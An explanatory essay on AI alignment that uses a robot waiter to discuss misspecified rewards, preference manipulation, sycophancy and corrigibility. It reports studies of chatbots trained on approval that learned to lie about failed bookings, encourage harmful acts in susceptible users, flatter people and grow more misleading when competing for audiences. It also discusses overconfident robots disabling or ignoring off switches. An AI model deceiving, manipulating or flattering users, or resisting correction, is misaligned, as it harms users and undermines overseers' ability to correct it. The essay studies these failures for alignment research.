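Employees may also care about things their bonus ignores. A waiter who likes people, for example, can work for tips and still be kind to a table that won't leave any. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that a company may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the badly measured activity. The company can then reward profits strongly without the manager neglecting the rest. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau (2026) uses the same argument to explain why some firms with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who care about those commitments but pay them little for results in that area.

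This suggests building good manners into the robot before giving it a reward for tips. Claudius had something like the right bias, but too little concern for money to balance it. The comparison with managers may not hold under training, though. A bonus gives a kind manager a reason to be less kind, while training on tips changes the robot's policy itself and could gradually remove any manners that don't increase tips.

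People are also slow to find new ways to raise a proxy. A waiter tries a few tactics, sees a few dozen tables a week and avoids anything embarrassing or illegal. Software in a thousand restaurants could test more greetings in an evening than a waiter does in a career, and use the best one in every restaurant by the next morning. The success of crude proxies in firms is good evidence that they can work when the pressure to raise them is weak, and a robot with a small, fixed set of actions may be just as safe. It is much weaker evidence that they will work for a robot that can keep inventing tactics, especially if those tactics also change what diners consider a normal tip.

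## When the agent can change the people who score it

Diners score a robot through tips, ratings and smiles, which all depend on what they like, believe and expect. A robot that talks to diners can influence all three. It could, for example, change what they consider a normal tip. It can therefore earn more reward either by giving diners what they want or by changing their preferences to match what it provides.

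### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) count an agent as influencing a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. This includes influence the person may welcome, such as when a waiter gets a diner to love oysters.

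*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes kinds of influence by what the person knows and accepts. Influence is persuasion if people know that someone is trying to influence them and go along with it, and coercion if they know but don't agree. Manipulation probably requires that they don't fully know. It doesn't require lies, because someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can describe real, recent plane crashes.

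A designer can ask four questions about a suspicious behaviour:

- Does the agent have an incentive? It does if changing the person raises its reward, though it may not act on that incentive. One test is to break the link. If the robot stops handing out sweets once sweets stop raising tips, it was giving them for the tips.
- Is the influence covert, so that people don't realise what the agent is doing to them?
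- Does it harm people, compared with what would have happened otherwise?
- Do they endorse the change afterwards?

Philosophers disagree about which of these features make something manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. But a guilt trip can be open and still seem manipulative. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. That account fits a con artist better than a robot, which may have learned a trick from tips without having any view about norms.

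A waiter who brings sweets just before the bill has a clear incentive, since unexpected extra sweets raised tips from 19% to 23% in the New Jersey experiment. Diners can see the sweets but may not guess their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists doing someone a small favour before making a request as a tactic that could reasonably be called manipulation. But this is mild manipulation at worst, since the extra tip is $2 on a $50 bill and most diners probably wouldn't mind if they learned the reason for the sweets.

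The clearest case of manipulation is a second waiter, who pretends to be a diner's friend. The pretence works only while it is hidden, since few people would be moved by "I tell everyone I missed them because it raises tips." A lonely man might start eating there four times a week and spending money he needs for rent. If asked, he might say that these evenings are the best part of his life. That endorsement counts for little because it depends on his false belief that the waiter is his friend, so the designer should ask what he would say if he knew the truth.

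A third waiter keeps filling glasses until the diners are drunk and generous. This may do the most harm, but a rule against covert influence might not forbid it, because the diners can see the wine arriving. Their endorsement also depends on when someone asks, since they may be delighted with the waiter at midnight but not at breakfast.

### When it pays to change someone's tastes

The same conflict between a person's earlier and later judgements can arise without alcohol. Suppose Ana visits the restaurant twice, and the robot's reward is her rating of each evening. She usually orders the burger and rates an evening with it at 5. If the robot pesters her into trying the spicy tofu on her first visit, she rates that evening at 3. By her second visit she has acquired a taste for tofu, so she would rate an evening with tofu at 9 and one with the burger at 4.

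A robot that looks only one visit ahead brings the burger, because 5 is more than 3. A robot that counts both visits pesters her, because 3 + 9 = 12 is more than 5 + 5 = 10. If a discount factor γ applies once per visit, pestering pays whenever

3 + 9γ > 5 + 5γ, or γ > 0.5.

The robot loses two points once for pestering and gains four points on every later visit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting in which a person can have either of two sets of preferences and the change is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The agent's total reward is back to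 zero after the second step and positive from the third.

A shorter horizon would protect Ana and Bob, but it can strengthen the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but reduces trust over time, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps recommending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. The waiter who gets diners drunk also benefits from a short horizon, since they tip before the hangover starts.

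### Whose preferences should count

Instead of changing the horizon, the designer could change whose judgement counts. The robot pesters Ana because it scores each evening by her taste at the time. Here is what happens under other rules, assuming that without the robot she would have gone on preferring burgers:

| Taste used to score both evenings | Burger twice | Tofu twice | What the robot does |
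| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's taste at the time | 10 | 12 | Pesters her |
| Her taste at the end | 10 | 18 | Pesters her |
| Her taste at the start | 10 | 6 | Brings the burger |
| The taste she would have had without the robot | 10 | 6 | Brings the burger |

Using her final taste gives the robot the strongest incentive to change her, though it seems reasonable if people grow wiser with experience. The robot would pester her even if she came only once, because she would rate the tofu a 9 afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

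Scoring by Ana's original taste removes the reward for making her easier to please, but it can also hold her to a taste she no longer has. Suppose a friend introduces her to tofu between visits, and she now asks for it. The burger still scores higher by her original taste, so the robot has a reason to ignore her order or talk her out of it. And if something has already manipulated people's preferences when the designer first measures them, the robot will preserve the manipulated preferences.

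An agent that scores outcomes by a person's original preferences can even change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that scores by this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

The counterfactual rule uses the preferences people would have had without the agent. It handles the case of Ana's friend well, since Ana would have come to like tofu anyway and the robot can bring it. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and "without the robot" could mean a human waiter, no waiter or the restaurant next door, which may have a pushier robot. People's tastes can also get worse on their own. If a diner would have become an alcoholic anyway, the rule gives the robot full credit for serving him all the wine he now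 craves. The rule also gives no credit for improving someone's preferences beyond what they would have become, which is the point of some teaching and therapy.

A more cautious proposal by Carroll, Foote and colleagues allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the agent do nothing. The original Ana scores two evenings of tofu at 6 and two burgers at 10, so the robot may not pester her. This rule protects people well, but in many situations the only policy it allows is to do nothing. All eight objectives the researchers compared either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious to be much use.

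Most people would forgive a waiter who nagged Ana into trying tofu if she ended up liking it. Fewer would forgive the waiter if the tofu were whisky and Ana were a recovering alcoholic. The formula gives both cases the same score if the numbers are the same, so the designer needs another basis for deciding which changes are acceptable.

### Training a chatbot on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how far an agent might go to please the people who score it. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested.

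Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in this weather. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted it to.

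The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and encouraged that behaviour, while treating everyone else properly.

A chatbot can raise its approval rate by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice pleases 98% of users, while giving the susceptible 2% encouragement instead pleases all of them. The company sees a small improvement in approval. If it reads 100 random conversations to check, there is a 13% chance that none of them involves a susceptible user.

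Attempts to prevent the harm worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often showed no change.

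The model is old and small, and the users were simulated by other models. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. So the experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted harm when some users reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward it.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, in April 2025. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

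The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings.

The episode is stronger evidence about using approval as a test. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it because of the users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test results look good.

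In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But scoring a chatbot on long-term satisfaction also increases its reward for making people easier to satisfy, as the robot did with Ana.

### What flattery does to people

People could like being flattered without being harmed by it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in how people handle quarrels. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

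They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

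An agent rewarded for ratings or return visits would therefore learn to agree with people. It's less clear that agreement harmed these people, because nobody had established who was right in their quarrels. Two further experiments give better evidence of harm, although their 1,605 participants only imagined being in the quarrels. In each quarrel, Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be wrong. Participants who read an agreeable reply were again less willing to make amends, and by a larger margin (1.0 to 1.45 points).

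None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So the difference could come from the agreeable chatbot making people more stubborn, the critical one making them more contrite, or both.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not help much. In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, some people believed that a human had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. People can know that an AI wrote the reply without knowing that it would have agreed with the other side too.

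Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions and served as the ordinary chatbot that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They tested how often each version ended up with the right answer when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed political questions with one version and rated it out of 5.

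The objective version was right most often, at 82%, but people rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. People's ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly, even though the ordinary version was right 60% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one only 9%.

Training a model on such ratings would push it away from the objective style. Once it was as agreeable as the ordinary version, the ratings would do little to encourage or discourage further sycophancy. But the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences.

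The objective version may also have scored badly because of its tone. The instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed with people and how warm it was, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. If tone was the problem, a designer could fix it without giving up accuracy. Sycophancy also did no detectable damage to the emails that another 198 people wrote with feedback from the chatbots. Their final drafts were about equally good with all four versions.

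Some users do notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People described testing ChatGPT with business ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question in different ways, and comparing its answers with other chatbots' answers. A diner could test the robot similarly by praising a dish the restaurant doesn't serve and seeing whether the robot agrees.

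But most of these tests take effort and some knowledge of the subject. We also can't tell from the posts how many people never notice, since those people have no reason to complain. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Some Reddit users wanted affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing it entirely may be a mistake.

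A designer might instead have software search the robot's conversations for manipulative tactics, but a robot could pass this check and still change diners' minds a great deal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making people dependent on it, or helpful. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The tactics that existing detection methods found didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models' direct predictions of the movement correlated with it at about .3 to .5.

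### Competing for an audience

A restaurant owner who knows all this may still want a flattering robot if the restaurant across the street has one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. Another model played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of texts. The two writing models then learned to write more like the chosen texts and, in the version shown here, to predict the audience's comments.

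| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

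Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The most worrying result is that Qwen's misleading social media posts nearly tripled. But Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so a model can win an audience without becoming more deceptive.

The increases are also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. But like the simulated customers, real people who compared Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's more often, in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

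All these gains are relative to an untrained rival. If two restaurants train equally good robots this way, each goes back to winning half the customers instead of 56%, and their robots are slightly more misleading than before. Whichever owner stops training this way first loses business. El and Zou warn of such a race to the bottom. When they matched models trained by two different methods against each other, neither side won more than 54% of the contests. But they didn't keep retraining the rivals against each other, so the study doesn't show whether deception would keep growing.

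### Good service influences people too

Someone might object that these worries would condemn all good service. Waiters recommend dishes, calm angry parents and warn people about the chillies, and diners are glad they do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses maths exercises for students. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. Students can also consent to this influence, and often ask for it.

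The objection is right that a designer shouldn't try to eliminate influence. But a robot rewarded only for ratings has the same reason to persuade a diner with a nut allergy to avoid the satay as to persuade another that her spoiled wine is meant to taste like vinegar, because both diners leave happier than they otherwise would have. The designer therefore has to specify in the objective which kinds of influence are acceptable.

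One way is to list the parts of a person that the robot shouldn't try to change, such as their taste for alcohol or their trust in it. The designer then trains the robot as if its actions had no effect on these. This leaves the robot with no incentive to make diners drink more, although it may still do so by accident. The list is hard to draw up because including mood gives the robot no reason to cheer anyone up, while leaving mood out lets it raise its score through false friendship.

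The designer could also let diners decide. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender system take the answer into account. Companies could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A robot waiter could ask a diner whether she wants recommendations and how much she plans to drink. Her answers are better evidence of what she wants than what she says after three glasses of wine. But if she asks the robot to stop at two and the restaurant makes most of its profit on wine, the owner may not want the robot to follow her request.

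## Treating the stated objective as incomplete evidence

In the designs described so far, the robot maximises whatever objective it has, so any mistake in the objective affects how it serves people. A designer could instead build a robot that treats the written objective as evidence of what people want, and that acts more carefully where this evidence is weak. The designer then doesn't need to write a perfect objective, but does have to tell the robot how people's words and actions relate to what they want.

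### Reading a reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, as judged by the true objective, in the situations they had in mind:

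P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in those situations, and β is higher for designers who are better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible objective, given the reward the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot waiter for cheerful remarks and tests it in quiet rooms with ordinary diners. The designer could have rewarded reserved service instead, which has a value of 0 at every table. Let β be 2, and let the robot start by giving equal probability to three things the owner may want.

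| What the owner may want | Value of cheerfulness to ordinary diners | Value of cheerfulness to mourners | Chance that the designer writes this reward | Probability after seeing the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerfulness for everyone | 1 | 1 | 88% | 47% |
| Cheerfulness, except for mourners | 1 | −5 | 88% | 47% |
| Reserve for everyone | −1 | −5 | 12% | 6% |

The 88% is e²/(e² + 1). After seeing the reward, the robot is 94% sure that ordinary diners should get cheerful remarks, up from 67%. Then a party comes in from a funeral. The test rooms contained no mourners, so the robot can't tell whether the owner would make an exception for them. A robot that takes the reward literally will make cheerful remarks to them. A robot that averages over the three possibilities expects a cheerful remark to be worth −2.2 at this table and 0.87 at an ordinary one, so it is reserved with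 the mourners and cheerful with everyone else.

Averaging over plausible objectives would still produce jokes if the robot started out nearly certain that everybody likes them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead had their simulated robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible objectives. The designer's reward covered only dirt, grass and a destination, but the test maps also contained lava. The cautious robot drove into the lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. Both robots did worse when software first had to label each patch of ground as a terrain the designer knew about, because it sometimes labelled lava as the destination. A robot waiter whose camera can only label parties as families, couples or business lunches would similarly mislabel a group of mourners.

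Caution also has drawbacks. The researchers point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A waiter that plans for the worst case would be reserved with a party celebrating a lottery win. If it took the 6% possibility in the table seriously, it would be reserved with everyone. The robot also can't infer an objective that it can't represent.

### One reward per setting

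The same method can make rewards easier to write. A designer normally adjusts one reward until it works in every test setting, and a change that fixes the breakfast room may spoil the wine bar. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each setting. The robot then looks for objectives under which every one of these rewards would have produced good behaviour in its own setting:

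P(objective | all the rewards) ∝ P(objective) × P(reward 1 | objective, setting 1) × P(reward 2 | objective, setting 2) × …

The rewards don't have to agree. If the breakfast room has no wine glasses, its reward can set any penalty for breaking them, and the robot learns about glasses from the reward for the wine bar.

Thirty people tried both methods on a simulated navigation task, and another 60 tried them on a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a single one. The combined result also had 69.8% less regret (how far the robot falls short of the best possible behaviour) in new settings. When Ratner and colleagues treated the single reward as evidence too, its regret fell but stayed higher than that of the separate rewards, so part of the benefit comes from dividing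 up the work.

The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, whereas a restaurant's designer would have to know what good service looks like. The advantage also shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret in follow-up studies with a wider range of settings. It was clearest when each setting contained only some of the relevant features, and nearly vanished when every setting contained all of them. Speed, noise and courtesy matter in nearly every dining room, so a restaurant may gain less than these experiments suggest.

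### Clues that people leave behind

People also reveal what they want without writing anything. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves, with later points discounted so that it hurries. The robot might track oil onto the furniture, knock over the wine cabinet, keep serving during a power cut or split each dish into several smaller ones. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that designers forget to mention what should stay the same because they are used to it.

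But the room contains evidence, since people have been acting on their preferences in it for years. The robot can simulate what they would have done under each possible objective, and favour the objectives that would probably have led to the room it sees. Suppose a vase stands beside a busy aisle. If careless staff had a 3% chance of breaking it each evening, the vase would have only a 5% chance of surviving 100 evenings. With careful staff and a risk of 0.1%, it would have a 90% chance. A robot that starts undecided and finds the vase intact after 100 evenings should therefore be 95% sure that the staff care about it. If the vase is on a high shelf, and the risks are 0.1% for careless staff and 0.01% for careful staff, the robot should be only 52% sure.

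Shah and Krasheninnikov's algorithm failed in a case like that of the high shelf, where the vase was far from the person's usual path. They tested it only in small simulated rooms, and it requires a model of how the world works. The state of the room can also conflict with the owner's request. A messy dining room suggests that nobody minds a mess, even if the owner has just asked the robot to tidy up.

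Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such clues as choices. To interpret one, the designer specifies what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The robot then assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the value of that behaviour). Here is how this could work for the waiter:

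| Clue | What the person could have done instead | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The designer writes a reward | Write a different reward | The behaviour that the reward produces in the test rooms |
| A diner switches the robot off | Leave it on | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| A diner pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it further, or another way | The original path, bent to fit the push |
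| A diner says "Don't reach across me" | Say something else | Any path that fits the words |
| The floor is clean | Leave it dirty | The past behaviour that would lead to such a floor |

If a diner switches off a robot carrying a flaming dessert towards the curtains, the robot should conclude that stopping was better than continuing, and avoid curtains in future. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, adds that the kind of feedback people choose is also informative, because they may switch a robot off to prevent a disaster but correct it by hand when the problem is minor.

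The designer can easily get the list of options wrong. A diner who puts up with an hour of jokes may not know that the robot has an off switch. If the robot assumes that the diner chose to leave it on, it will wrongly conclude that the diner liked the jokes.

### Sharing an objective the robot doesn't know

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their respective actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot's goal is to get the person what they want, so if it learns that they want coffee in the morning, it tries to bring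 them some but doesn't start wanting coffee for itself.

The person and the robot share the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot what they value. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would reasonably make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

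The robot has a reason to ask and to accept the answer. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a table would enjoy hearing it sing "Happy Birthday", which would be worth 3, and a 30% chance that the song would mortify someone, which would be worth −5. Singing is worth 0.6 on average, and staying silent is worth 0. If the robot asks the host, and the host knows whether the song is welcome, it sings only when it should, which is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves more generally that if the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than acting or stopping without them, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that either decision could be right. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working even if nobody has programmed it to obey, whereas a robot with a fixed reward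 for singing could only lose reward by asking.

### When deferring stops paying

This argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the host gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 2.1 − 3.6e, which beats singing without asking only if e is below 42%. A robot that is 99% sure the song is welcome will ask only if the host is wrong less than 1.7% of the time. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to people. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot can also be sure and wrong, and then it ignores people when they most need to correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

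A robot can pursue the wrong objective even when it is far from certain of it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. If the person wants the first shape, the only sensible move is to put a block at the side. If the person wants the second, the side and the top are equally good. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the person wants the first shape but the robot starts out 70% sure of the second, the robot is still 54% sure of the second after seeing that block, so it finishes the second shape. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person has no move that prevents this.

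Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot read the move as a deliberate signal, since someone who wanted the other shape could have used the top. But Milli finds that a robot infers people's goals more robustly if it assumes they are simply pursuing those goals, even when they may be trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that reading actions as signals makes a robot more responsive, whether or not its model of people is accurate. Both may be right, because a robot that reads a lot into small gestures is easier to steer, both on purpose and by accident.

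The robot's model of what people might want can also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a system should accept human redirection even when its code contains errors, and re-examines assistance games with that in mind. If the waiter's code cannot represent embarrassment, for example, the robot may be certain that the song is harmless. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more basically that the robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has but must assume that the person has one. The owner who won't accept a guest's humiliation for any amount of tips may not have one.

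A restaurant also has to decide whose objective the robot shares. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) mentions versions of the game in which a robot serves several people, but the mathematics can't determine how much the owner's wine sales should count against a diner's wish to stop at two glasses.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant can see what the person builds but not the plan. It uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then plans its own actions from these predictions.

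People built the same house alone and with three different helpers. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the rest, so it learned from corrections without asking questions.

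This is good evidence that the approach can work with a huge number of possible goals. But a building plan specifies where each block belongs, and no such plan exists for courtesy. The details of the reward also matter. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions, and warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from acting. A robot waiter rewarded only for the plates it carries would have the same reason to get in the human waiters' way.

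Chatbot training usually rewards single replies, which the researchers say discourages clarifying questions. They suggest using one language model to play a user with a task that the chatbot can't see, and another to judge at the end whether the chatbot completed it. That would make questions worthwhile. The judge would also be a proxy, though, and a chatbot could learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Three objections

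A diner orders a fourth glass of wine. He may want it and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to stay sober and be bad at resisting. He may even hate wine and be so bad at choosing that he always orders what he hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person makes decisions. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because even being able to predict everything he does wouldn't reveal what he wants. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because "he wants exactly what he does" is simpler than any realistic account of his weaknesses.

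Because the proof rules out learning from behaviour alone, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs some assumptions that it can't get from observation. They note that people must share some, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Milli's thesis shows how designers can use such assumptions. In her work on Twitter, she assumed that requests such as "don't show me this" were strong evidence of what people valued, and used them to work out what clicks and likes meant. In another chapter, she proves that choices made under temptation can't reveal what people wanted beforehand, so she infers those wants from how they restrict their own options in advance. A robot could similarly go by what the diner said at six o'clock about his drinking. Somebody would still have to decide that what he said at six should count for more than what he ordered at ten, because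 data about his drinking can't settle that.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by Wentworth, describes a problem that would remain even if people never made mistakes. People want things to be good, not just to seem good, but they think about those things using their own picture of the world. Suppose a widow in the funeral party asks the robot to set a place for her late husband so that he will feel welcome. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to his feeling welcome. A robot that adopts her picture of the world will adopt its errors too, while one that uses its own picture may have no way to express what she wants.

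Wentworth grants that some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that even an alien could recognise. "Hot soup" is probably one of these, and "authentic cooking" may not be. A commenter on the essay suggests that the robot should learn how people would want to handle such cases, since they have often valued things that turned out not to exist. The widow, for example, may well want the place set whether or not there are ghosts. Learning these preferences seems like the right aim, but nobody has turned it into a method yet.

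The more practical objection is that questions annoy diners. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer too often to be useful. The designer can partly address this by giving each question a penalty, as with the messages of the robot that crosses people's paths. If the penalty is 0.2, asking about the birthday song is worthwhile at 70% certainty, where it gains 1.5, but not at 99%, where it gains at most 0.05. The penalty should also depend on the moment. It is reasonable to ask mourners whether they would like cheerful service, but not to interrupt a eulogy to do so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats whether and when to offer help as a separate matter from what the person wants.

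### What contracts leave out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward to a contract. An agreement to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 has no terms for hurricanes or rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can think of everything that might happen, writing it all down costs too much, and courts can't check some of it. People also leave terms open on purpose when they expect to know more later. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models.

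Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Someone paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase in their path, even though their contract has no term about vases. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries will knock the vase over. Custom also keeps waiters from reading diners' messages over their shoulders or repeating what the last couple said about their marriage, though their contracts probably don't forbid either.

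Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots to learn to predict what a community would condemn in the situation at hand, because these norms vary too much for designers to write them all in. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, and unforgivable if the vase is sacred. Learning these norms is different from learning what a diner prefers, because the robot shouldn't tell a diner about the last couple's marriage even if he would love to hear about it.

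Norms could also have helped with the funeral. A robot that had learned how people treat mourners would have been nearly sure from the start that the owner wanted an exception for them, so it wouldn't have needed to ask. It would still have had to recognize that they were mourning, which a vision-language model could easily fail to do. Communities also condemn things they shouldn't. If diners' disapproval reflects their prejudices, as riders' tips to Uber drivers seem to, a robot that learns from that disapproval will learn the prejudices too.

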